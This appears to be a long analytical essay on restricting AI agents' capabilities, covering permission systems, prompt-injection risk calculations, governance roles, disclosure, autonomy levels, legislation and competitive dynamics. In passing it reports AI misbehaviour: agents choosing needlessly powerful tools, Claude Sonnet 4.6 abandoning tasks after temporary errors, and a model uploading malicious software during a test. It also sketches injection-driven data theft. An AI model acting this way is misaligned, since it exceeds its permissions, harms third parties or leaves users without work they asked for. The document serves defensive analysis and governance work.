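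Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 such tests and weighted the unnecessary actions by harm, from 1 for reading something needlessly to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. A list of permitted tool names still allowed 35.5% of the unnecessary actions, measured by weight. A list that also specified the exact details of each call, such as the account and amount, allowed only 0.2%. They wrote the second list from the benchmark's answers, which a real developer wouldn't have. Still, the gap suggests that restricting who an agent can pay may matter as much as deciding whether it can pay.

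The five real defences they tested fell between these two lists. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, Permission Assistant left 8.1% open, CaMeL 9.0% and Claude Code's auto mode 30.1%. The auto mode figure comes from banking, travel and office tasks, and it may do better at programming, Claude Code's main use. CaMeL let through 70.0% of the calls the tasks required, while Permission Assistant let through 96.1%. Tighter control therefore doesn't always make an agent less useful, and a developer should compare several designs before accepting a large loss of usefulness.

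Agents also differ in how often they use more power than they need. In the test of 11 models in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), six often chose needlessly powerful tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases. Models chose such tools more often after weaker ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help, and in one Qwen model the rate of needless use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

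Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models with a label on each tool showing how powerful it was. For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five larger models, the labels halved premature use of powerful tools, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Much of this reduction was only a delay, because the agent tried each weaker tool once and then used a powerful one. Labels and an instruction to prefer weaker tools worked better together, raising the share of tasks the agent completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, while overall completion fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

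In a small experiment in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents used needlessly powerful tools in 40% of runs. A tighter allowlist reduced this to zero, but task success fell by 10%.

Caution can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. In the test by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, got a temporary error from each, and reported the failure, although a second attempt would have worked.

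### A worked example

Completed tasks and successful attacks have no common unit, so a developer can try to compare them by converting both into money. Suppose an agent researches suppliers for a company and has access to its purchasing records. It does 1,000 tasks a week, 100 of which need the web. The company values each of those 100 tasks at $1, so open web access is worth $100 a week.

Suppose one task in 10,000 meets an attack, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss per week is:

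1,000 × 1/10,000 × 10% × $50,000 = $500

An allowlist of suppliers' websites would cover 80 of the 100 tasks and cut the success rate to 0.5%, which lowers the expected loss to $25.

| Web access | Value per week | Expected loss per week | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | $100 | $500 | −$400 |
| Allowlist | $80 | $25 | +$55 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Open access is only as good as no access when the expected loss is also $100, which happens at a success rate of 2%. To beat the allowlist's $55, open access needs a success rate below 0.9%, assuming the allowlist's own results stay the same. Between 0.9% and 2%, open access is better than no access but worse than the allowlist.

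### Why the sum can mislead

The answer depends on the attack rate, which nobody knows in the example. If one task in a million meets an attack, open access loses only $5 a week and beats the allowlist. The rate can also rise as more companies use agents. David C describes this pattern with SQL injection, an attack on websites' databases. It was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites depended on such databases and few had protected them. A company that uses this year's attack rate on its agent to estimate next year's may therefore badly underestimate it.

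The attack success rate is almost as uncertain. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully written attacks on four models succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agents chose each step as they went, and 79.05% when they planned first. *Trident* (2026) reports rates between 0% and 34.1% for four undefended models on AgentDojo, and all four did worse on another benchmark. A company could therefore find a published source for almost any of these rates to use in its calculation.

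Averages also don't show how rarely losses occur. In the example, open access leads to one successful attack about every two years. The company has a 59% chance of going a whole year without one, in which case it would see $5,200 in benefits and no losses. Its managers might reasonably think the warnings had been exaggerated, although the expected loss for the year was $26,000. A small company might also be unable to survive a single $50,000 loss, even if the benefits exceed the losses on average.

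The company may not pay for all the harm. Suppose $40,000 of the $50,000 loss falls on suppliers whose bank details were in the stolen records. The company then counts an expected loss of $100 a week instead of $500, so open access appears to break even, although the company and its suppliers together lose $400 a week on average. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software during a test, the people who installed the software had no part in deciding whether the model should have internet access.

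The $50,000 cost comes from combining web access with the purchasing records. Without the records, a successful attack might cost $500, and open access would lose only $5 a week. Similarly, the number of leak paths a new tool adds depends on the tools the agent already has. A company that prices each capability separately could approve ten reasonable additions and end up with an agent it would never have approved as a whole.

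### A practical test

The sum is still useful for finding which assumption matters most. A developer can then ask five questions that depend less on guesses.

| Question | Answer for the supplier agent |
|---|---|
| Which tasks need the capability? | 100 of the 1,000 each week |
| Would a narrower form do? | An allowlist covers 80 of the 100 |
| What does it combine with? | Purchasing records that an attacker could steal |
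| Can the harm be undone? | A bad recommendation can be corrected before anyone orders, but stolen records can't be recovered |
| What evidence would justify adding it? | A success rate below 0.9% against attackers who adapt to the defences |

The company can find out which tasks need a capability by checking its own records of what the agent did last month and where it got stuck. These records are a better guide than asking users whether they want web access, since most people would say yes to a free extra feature. If nobody can name a task that needs the capability, the company loses nothing by leaving it out.

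A narrower form of a capability can restrict what a tool can do, as well as which tools the agent has. For example, a payment tool might pay only existing suppliers, and a web tool might fetch pages but not submit forms. The results from *Ajar* suggest that restrictions on what a tool can do often provide most of the protection.

Looking at combinations can also reveal a way to keep the capability. The supplier agent's remaining 20 tasks need open web access but may not need the purchasing records. The company could give those tasks to a second agent that can browse freely and has no private data. A malicious page could still distort its findings, so somebody should check them before they reach the first agent or lead to an order. This recovers most of the $20 lost by using the allowlist.

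Whether harm can be undone should matter more than how large it is on average. If an agent saves a bad draft, someone can delete it and the company can learn from the mistake, but if the agent publishes customer records, the company learns too late to undo the harm. Capabilities that allow irreversible actions are therefore the best ones to leave out, or at least to limit firmly, even when the expected loss looks small.

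The company should decide what evidence it needs before it runs the tests, because a team that has already built a feature will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The break-even rate determines how much testing is needed. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of attacks succeed, testers need about 150 independent attack scenarios with no successes. For 0.9%, they need about 330. The result covers only attacks like the ones they tried. The company also has to repeat the tests when it changes the model or adds another tool.

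### How this compares with the British advice

In his advice for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on their behalf. He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker could get direct access to every tool the agent has, and to ask how bad that would be. The supplier agent's owners would imagine a stranger who could both read the purchasing records and use a web browser. The advantage of this approach is that they can see the problem even when nobody knows the attack rate.

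David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. An agent reading a stranger's email should have only the tools its owner would give that stranger. This rule deals with dangerous combinations more simply than the third question in the practical test, but it is also stricter, and many useful agents would fail it. For example, the supplier agent could not open its own records while reading a supplier's website, even if the site was on the allowlist.

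The advice is consistent with the practical test that limits should be enforced by ordinary software, not by the model's judgement. It gives less guidance on what a capability is worth, or on what evidence would justify adding one later. It does recommend keeping detailed logs, including failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right. Those logs could also give a company its first real estimate of how often its agent is attacked, though the estimate would include only attempts that leave a trace.

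David C goes further than the practical test, saying that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures, it may not be a good use for a language model. The supplier company might be able to use an ordinary program to download price lists from its 40 regular suppliers every night. The program couldn't answer an unusual question about a new supplier, but hidden text on a web page couldn't make it send the purchasing records to anyone.

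## Who decides what an agent cannot do?

The company in the last example could choose its agent's web access by weighing the advantages and disadvantages, but the people who trained the model and the people who built the software around it had already made many choices for the company. The suppliers whose bank details were in the records had no say. Any party that supplies part of an agent can leave capabilities out, and another party can often add them back.

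### The roles in 2023 and now

In 2023, OpenAI published an early account of these roles, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues named three main parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, including its instructions and tools. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the agent buy anything, and the airline could have required a person to confirm the booking. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable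 for every uncompensated direct harm.

Several parties now often share the deployer's role. A framework maintainer may write the harness, a product team may build on it, outside companies may supply connectors through MCP, and an administrator at the customer's firm may choose the settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

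Shavit and colleagues expected attackers to try to hijack agents but proposed no practices against it. Hijacking through prompt injection is now a main reason for leaving capabilities out.

| Party | What it can remove | What it can restore | Whom it can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knowledge, skills or the whole model | The same, in a later version | Everyone who uses the model on its servers, but nobody who has downloaded a copy |
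| Framework maintainer | Tools in the standard version | Any tool it chooses to write | Almost nobody if the code is open, since others can change it |
| Product team | Tools, memory and network access | Anything the model and platforms allow | Customers, within the product |
| Platform owner (browser, operating system, app store) | Access to devices, web pages or customers | The same access | Product teams and users, on its platform |
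| Deploying organisation | Connectors, sites or whole products | Features that are off by default | Its staff, on work accounts and devices |
| User | Any access they have granted | Default-off features and skipped approvals | The product's defaults, where it allows this |
| Government | Anything the law lets it ban | Permission, by lifting a ban | Everyone else within its jurisdiction |

### How an agent can regain email

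Suppose a company wants an office agent that can read email but never send it. An agent can send email through a mail connector, a shell command, or a webmail page where the user is logged in. Blocking one route doesn't help if another is open.

The model developer can't easily block any of the ways an agent could send email, because a language model only produces text and the software around it carries out the commands. Training the model to ask before sending or to refuse to write scams adds a guardrail but doesn't remove the capability. Removing every skill that could be used to send email would also remove the ability to write code or use a browser.

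A framework maintainer can leave out a mail tool, as Pi's maintainer did. But Pi has a shell, so the agent can still send mail with a short script, and the user can tell the agent to save that script as an extension. People outside the project can also add what a maintainer leaves out, as they did with MCP before Pi included it.

The product team has more control if it runs the agent on its own servers. It can offer a connector that only reads mail and give the agent no shell or browser. Default settings give it less control because customers can change them. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but the customer can change this when creating the agent. Agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can then work in the background without approval.

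A mail service can prevent an agent from sending mail, regardless of how the agent was built, by giving it a read-only login. Makers of browsers and operating systems can restrict which programs control a web page or read a mailbox, and an app store can refuse to list a product.

A website can refuse only an agent it recognises, and an agent working in the user's own browser can look like the user. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, only seven had published stable technical details that websites could use to identify them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself.

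A company administrator can disable the mail connector for all staff, who then can't turn it back on. But an employee can still open webmail in a browser that an agent controls, or forward work messages to a personal account connected to another agent. The administrator would have to restrict those routes too.

Finally, users can replace a cautious default with a standing permission, as Matt Robb did when he chose "always allow" for Muse. They can also revoke access on their own.

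An agent that can send email may also get around the lack of other capabilities. For example, if it can't make payments, it could email someone in accounts and persuade them to pay. Shavit and colleagues described this kind of workaround in 2023 and suggested that deployers let agents contact the outside world only through monitored channels.

### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent needs to know which limits the developer has set and which it must set itself. The AI Agent Index shows how little of this is public. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues compiled it from public sources and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. OpenAI has since withdrawn two of them, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, and the index is too old to include Muse or OpenAI's dots.

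Only four agents had published agent-specific safety evaluations: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, nine of which had no published agent-specific safety evaluation.

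Some developers rely on tests of the underlying model instead. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says many "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". Testing the model alone can't show how an agent will behave once a product team gives it memory and access to a mailbox and a shell.

The index counts several controls that restrict what an agent can do by itself, but it doesn't count how many developers publish an upper limit on autonomy.

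| Documented control | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what tools may do | 8 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Approval for high-risk steps in a browser, such as payments | 4 |
| Approval for sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands | 3 |

Four agents, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx, ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. These figures may understate how many agents have such controls, since a developer can build a sandbox without describing it. But customers can't plan around an undisclosed limit or notice when an update removes it.

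Platforms for building business agents often leave the protections to their customers. Seven of the 13 platforms in the index described optional guardrails but no sandbox. Customers who assume the platform has already restricted their agents may therefore leave out protections that nobody else has provided.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale that could make such limits easier to describe. It defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and distinguishes this from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. Developers reduce an agent's agency when they leave out a tool, and its autonomy when they require approval for its actions.

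Each level corresponds to a role for the user. For an agent that helps with email, the levels might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user writes the email, and the agent suggests wording when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can edit the draft or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent writes the email and asks the user for advice and preferences |
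| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but asks before consequential steps, such as sending |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sends the email, and the user can only read the log or shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can give a very capable agent little of it. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it may be justified in a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

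Staufer and colleagues use the same scale in the index and place browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are often at level 1 or 2 while being designed, but at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. The person who sets up such an agent therefore has much more control over it than the employees who later work alongside it.

### Certificates that set an upper limit

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A government body, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could read.

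A certificate would cover a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool that could change a database, for example, though a small change might need only a quick review.

Certification would suit a business agent with a fixed set of tools much better than a personal agent. A user who can connect a dot to thousands of apps could change the certified combination every day, and Pi can write itself a new tool mid-task. The issuer would have to certify a whole range of possible tools or forbid users from adding tools.

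Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level of autonomy by first giving it tasks to do alone. If it fails, testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs with ordinary work. Showing that it will never exceed its level is harder, because testers would also need to see what it does when an attacker misleads it or an obstacle blocks its task.

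A lower autonomy level also doesn't guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, it may be about as risky as a level 5 agent. Users tend to approve almost everything, so an upper limit on autonomy would work best alongside limits on tools. The certificates are still only a proposal, and no organization appears to issue them.

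### What governments can forbid

Governments could fix some limits that neither companies nor users could undo. So far, the White House has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks:

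- controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord also says companies should make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards instead of leaving this to AI companies.

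Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least. Its original version, from July, required model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

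The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

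Two other bills concern more specific capabilities. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). On 7 December, California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

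The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is already binding law, though its duties take effect in stages. It bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and some kinds of harmful manipulation. Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, must keep logs and allow people to oversee and stop them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model.

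| Measure | Status | What it could forbid | Main processes it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | Internal controls and audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Dangerous models | Evaluations and reporting |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release without approval | Evaluation before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Dangerous models, and in effect fully automated AI research | Government testing and human oversight |
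| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Systems that the developer can't stop | Keeping a means of shutdown |
| California package | Bills | Self-improving AI, temporarily | Safety standards and shutdown plans |
| EU AI Act | Law | Certain uses, and models the Commission orders withdrawn | Documentation, testing, oversight and incident reports |

Most of these measures apply to whole models or particular uses. They would leave companies and users to decide whether an ordinary office agent can send email or remember past conversations. A regulator could keep a model it finds too dangerous off the market, but a product team could still connect an approved model to a shell and a mailbox.

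Developers are also trying to influence these laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. This is one critic's reading of a draft, but developers do have an interest in keeping these decisions for themselves.

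### Should users have the final say?

Users know their own work better than a developer or regulator does. A programmer may need an agent that runs commands all night, while someone sorting holiday photos does not. A single limit strict enough for the most careless user would be a nuisance to everyone else. Shavit and colleagues also think users should often be able to overrule an agent's default preferences, such as not spending money, though the agent may still need to refuse to cause deliberate harm.

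Leaving the choice to users is reasonable if they understand the risk and bear most of the harm, but often they don't understand it. Robb, for example, didn't expect "always allow" to cover sharing a home address. Shavit and colleagues suggest that responsibility could depend on expertise. The doctor may bear more of it when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, and the company may bear more when it sells the agent to the public as a diagnostic app.

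Users also can't consent for other people, such as friends whose messages are in a connected mailbox. When an agent sends email, recipients may not know they are dealing with software, since 21 of the 30 agents in the index had no documented practice of disclosing this by default.

Still, a risk to others doesn't automatically justify removing a capability. People can already send harmful emails themselves, and the law usually deals with the harm afterwards. This can work for agents too if the victim can find out who was responsible and money can repair the damage. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier linked to its user, at least for high-stakes dealings. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help someone whose computer was hacked with an agent's help, because they would never have had a chance to check the identifier.

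People usually can't switch off someone else's agent. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that the deployer and the data centre operator should be able to stop it when the user can't or won't, and should share responsibility for continuing harm they could have prevented. To do this, they would need to know roughly what their customers' agents are doing, which creates a privacy risk.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability can do a lot of good because developers can improve many agents at once. But if they also had to pay for harm from capabilities that customers had restored, they might remove those capabilities for everyone. The EU AI Act partly avoids this problem by making a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use take on the original provider's duties.

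The case for letting users decide is strongest when an agent's mistakes are reversible and mainly affect the user. This is true of an agent that only drafts email, so its user can reasonably decide how much of the mailbox it reads, with some regard for the people who wrote the messages. Sending thousands of messages to strangers is hard to undo and mainly affects other people, and the mail service is well placed to limit it. A daily cap on outgoing messages protects recipients whether a product team, an administrator or the user turned sending on.

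## Do omissions last when competitors ship the feature?

A company that leaves a useful feature out of its agent may lose customers to a rival that includes it, so it might ship the feature even if it would rather wait. Its decision depends on how many customers it could lose and how much it would have to pay for any harm the feature causes.

### Two companies and one feature

Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and each is deciding whether to let its agent send email without approval. If only one company ships the feature, it takes customers worth 8 from the other. If both ship it, no customers switch. Each company that ships also bears an expected cost of 5 from incidents. The numbers are invented and could stand for millions of dollars. One company's results look like this:

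| | Rival abstains | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company abstains | 0 | −8 |
| Company ships | 8 − 5 = 3 | −5 |

The company does better by shipping whatever its rival does. It gains 3 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and loses 5 instead of 8 if the rival ships. The rival faces the same choice, so both ship and each ends at −5, although each would have ended at 0 if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

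If the expected cost of incidents rises to 9, a company that ships alone ends at 8 − 9 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if neither ships. If its rival ships, a company loses 9 by shipping too and 8 by abstaining. Both companies therefore abstain and end at 0. Each is 5 better off than before the cost rose, because neither has to fear that the other will ship. Their decision changes when the cost passes 8.

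A company's decision depends only on the costs it pays. Suppose each company's incidents cost 9, but other people pay 4 of that. Each company pays only 5, so both ship the feature, and incidents cost 18 in total. If liability rules made each company pay the full 9, both would leave the feature out. A law against the feature would have the same effect, since neither company could take customers from the other by shipping it.

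If a reputation for caution also brings a company recruits or customers worth more than 3, abstaining is better even when the loss from incidents is only 5. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and he has a stake in the theory because it is part of his case for Anthropic's existence.

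Companies also face such choices repeatedly. Suppose two companies decide every quarter whether to ship the feature, and each holds back only as long as the other does. A company that ships first gains 3 in that quarter but loses 5 in every later one, so after two quarters it is worse off than if it had waited. The losses deter a company only if it cares about later quarters and expects its rival to notice. Anyone can see whether a rival's agent sends email, but it is much harder to see whether the rival trains its models offline.

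The example ignores the effect on customers. If the feature's value to them exceeds the losses from the incidents, companies that omit it protect themselves but leave their customers worse off.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest with much higher stakes, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

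Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

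A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en

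The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Extra competitors raise that chance because a team with many rivals expects to lose, so it gives up less by taking risks.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, capability can add up to 2 to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds 1. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

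| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. With enmity set to 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team gives a safety level of only 0.3.

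If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also see some value in teams keeping their capabilities secret, though they note that this makes trust harder to build. Their finding is about knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowledge of rivals' precautions could have the opposite effect, as in the repeated email example, where each company abstains because it can see that the other is abstaining.

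The model fits the race to build the most capable AI better than it fits competition over product features. Several companies can sell agents at once, and most incidents harm a limited number of people. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but in 2026 OpenAI lost almost two weeks of its main training work because of an isolation failure.

### How long omissions have lasted

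The cases from earlier sections show how long some omissions survived in practice.

| Omission | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did a substitute safeguard come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 model | 9 months, in 2019 | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | No |
| Internet access in Codex | 18 days, in 2025 | OpenAI let some subscribers turn it on | An optional allowlist came with it, and access stayed off by default |
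| Memory in ChatGPT agent | Unclear; OpenAI introduced other agents with memory about 9 months later | Unclear | OpenAI named none |
| MCP in Pi | 10 months, to September 2026 | A new version included it, without a stated reason | No, and safety was not the reason for the omission |
| Public access to a Mythos-class model | 2 months, in 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 | Yes, classifiers for dangerous requests |
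| Live web access in Anthropic's evaluations | Since October 2026 | Still in force in early December | Not applicable |
| Live internet access in OpenAI's frontier training | Since October 2026 | Still in force in early December | Not applicable |
| General release of new Claude frontier models | Since November 2026 | Still in force in early December | Not applicable |

Three omissions made for safety have clearly ended, after lasting between 18 days and nine months. Anthropic had the strongest replacement safeguard ready when it ended one of them. OpenAI let Codex users limit internet access but did not require them to.

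None of the developers named a rival's product as the reason for restoring a capability. Competition may still have played a part, since a company has little reason to admit to it, and customers who ask for a feature may have seen it in a rival's product. The two graduate students who copied GPT-2 put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI, because withholding the original protected people much less once another full-size copy was public.

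The table probably makes omissions look shorter-lived than they are, because companies announce new features but rarely announce that they are still leaving one out. The table contains no clear case of a company keeping a popular feature out of a product for safety reasons for more than a year while its rivals sold it. The omission of memory from ChatGPT agent might be one, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever restored it.

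### What companies promise about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies on how a rival's behaviour could affect their own precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework for the case where another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It presented this as a response to changes among the leading developers, and set itself four conditions:

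- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The third condition is the easiest to interpret loosely. Once a dangerous system is on sale, a company can argue that a second one adds little risk, and every later company can argue the same. The fourth condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. If a rival's safeguards stop 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 95% to 61% and still be more protective.

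Despite the clause, the framework still slowed OpenAI in August 2026, when the company paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

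Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

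Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from others. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

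The same announcement gives evidence that restraint can spread between companies. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic says its classifiers came at a reasonable cost, which probably made them easier for others to copy.

Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two in this table apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

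| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
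| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first commitment works much like the race model with public capabilities, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A careless rival could end the commitment just by catching up.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. GovAI, an AI governance research group, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

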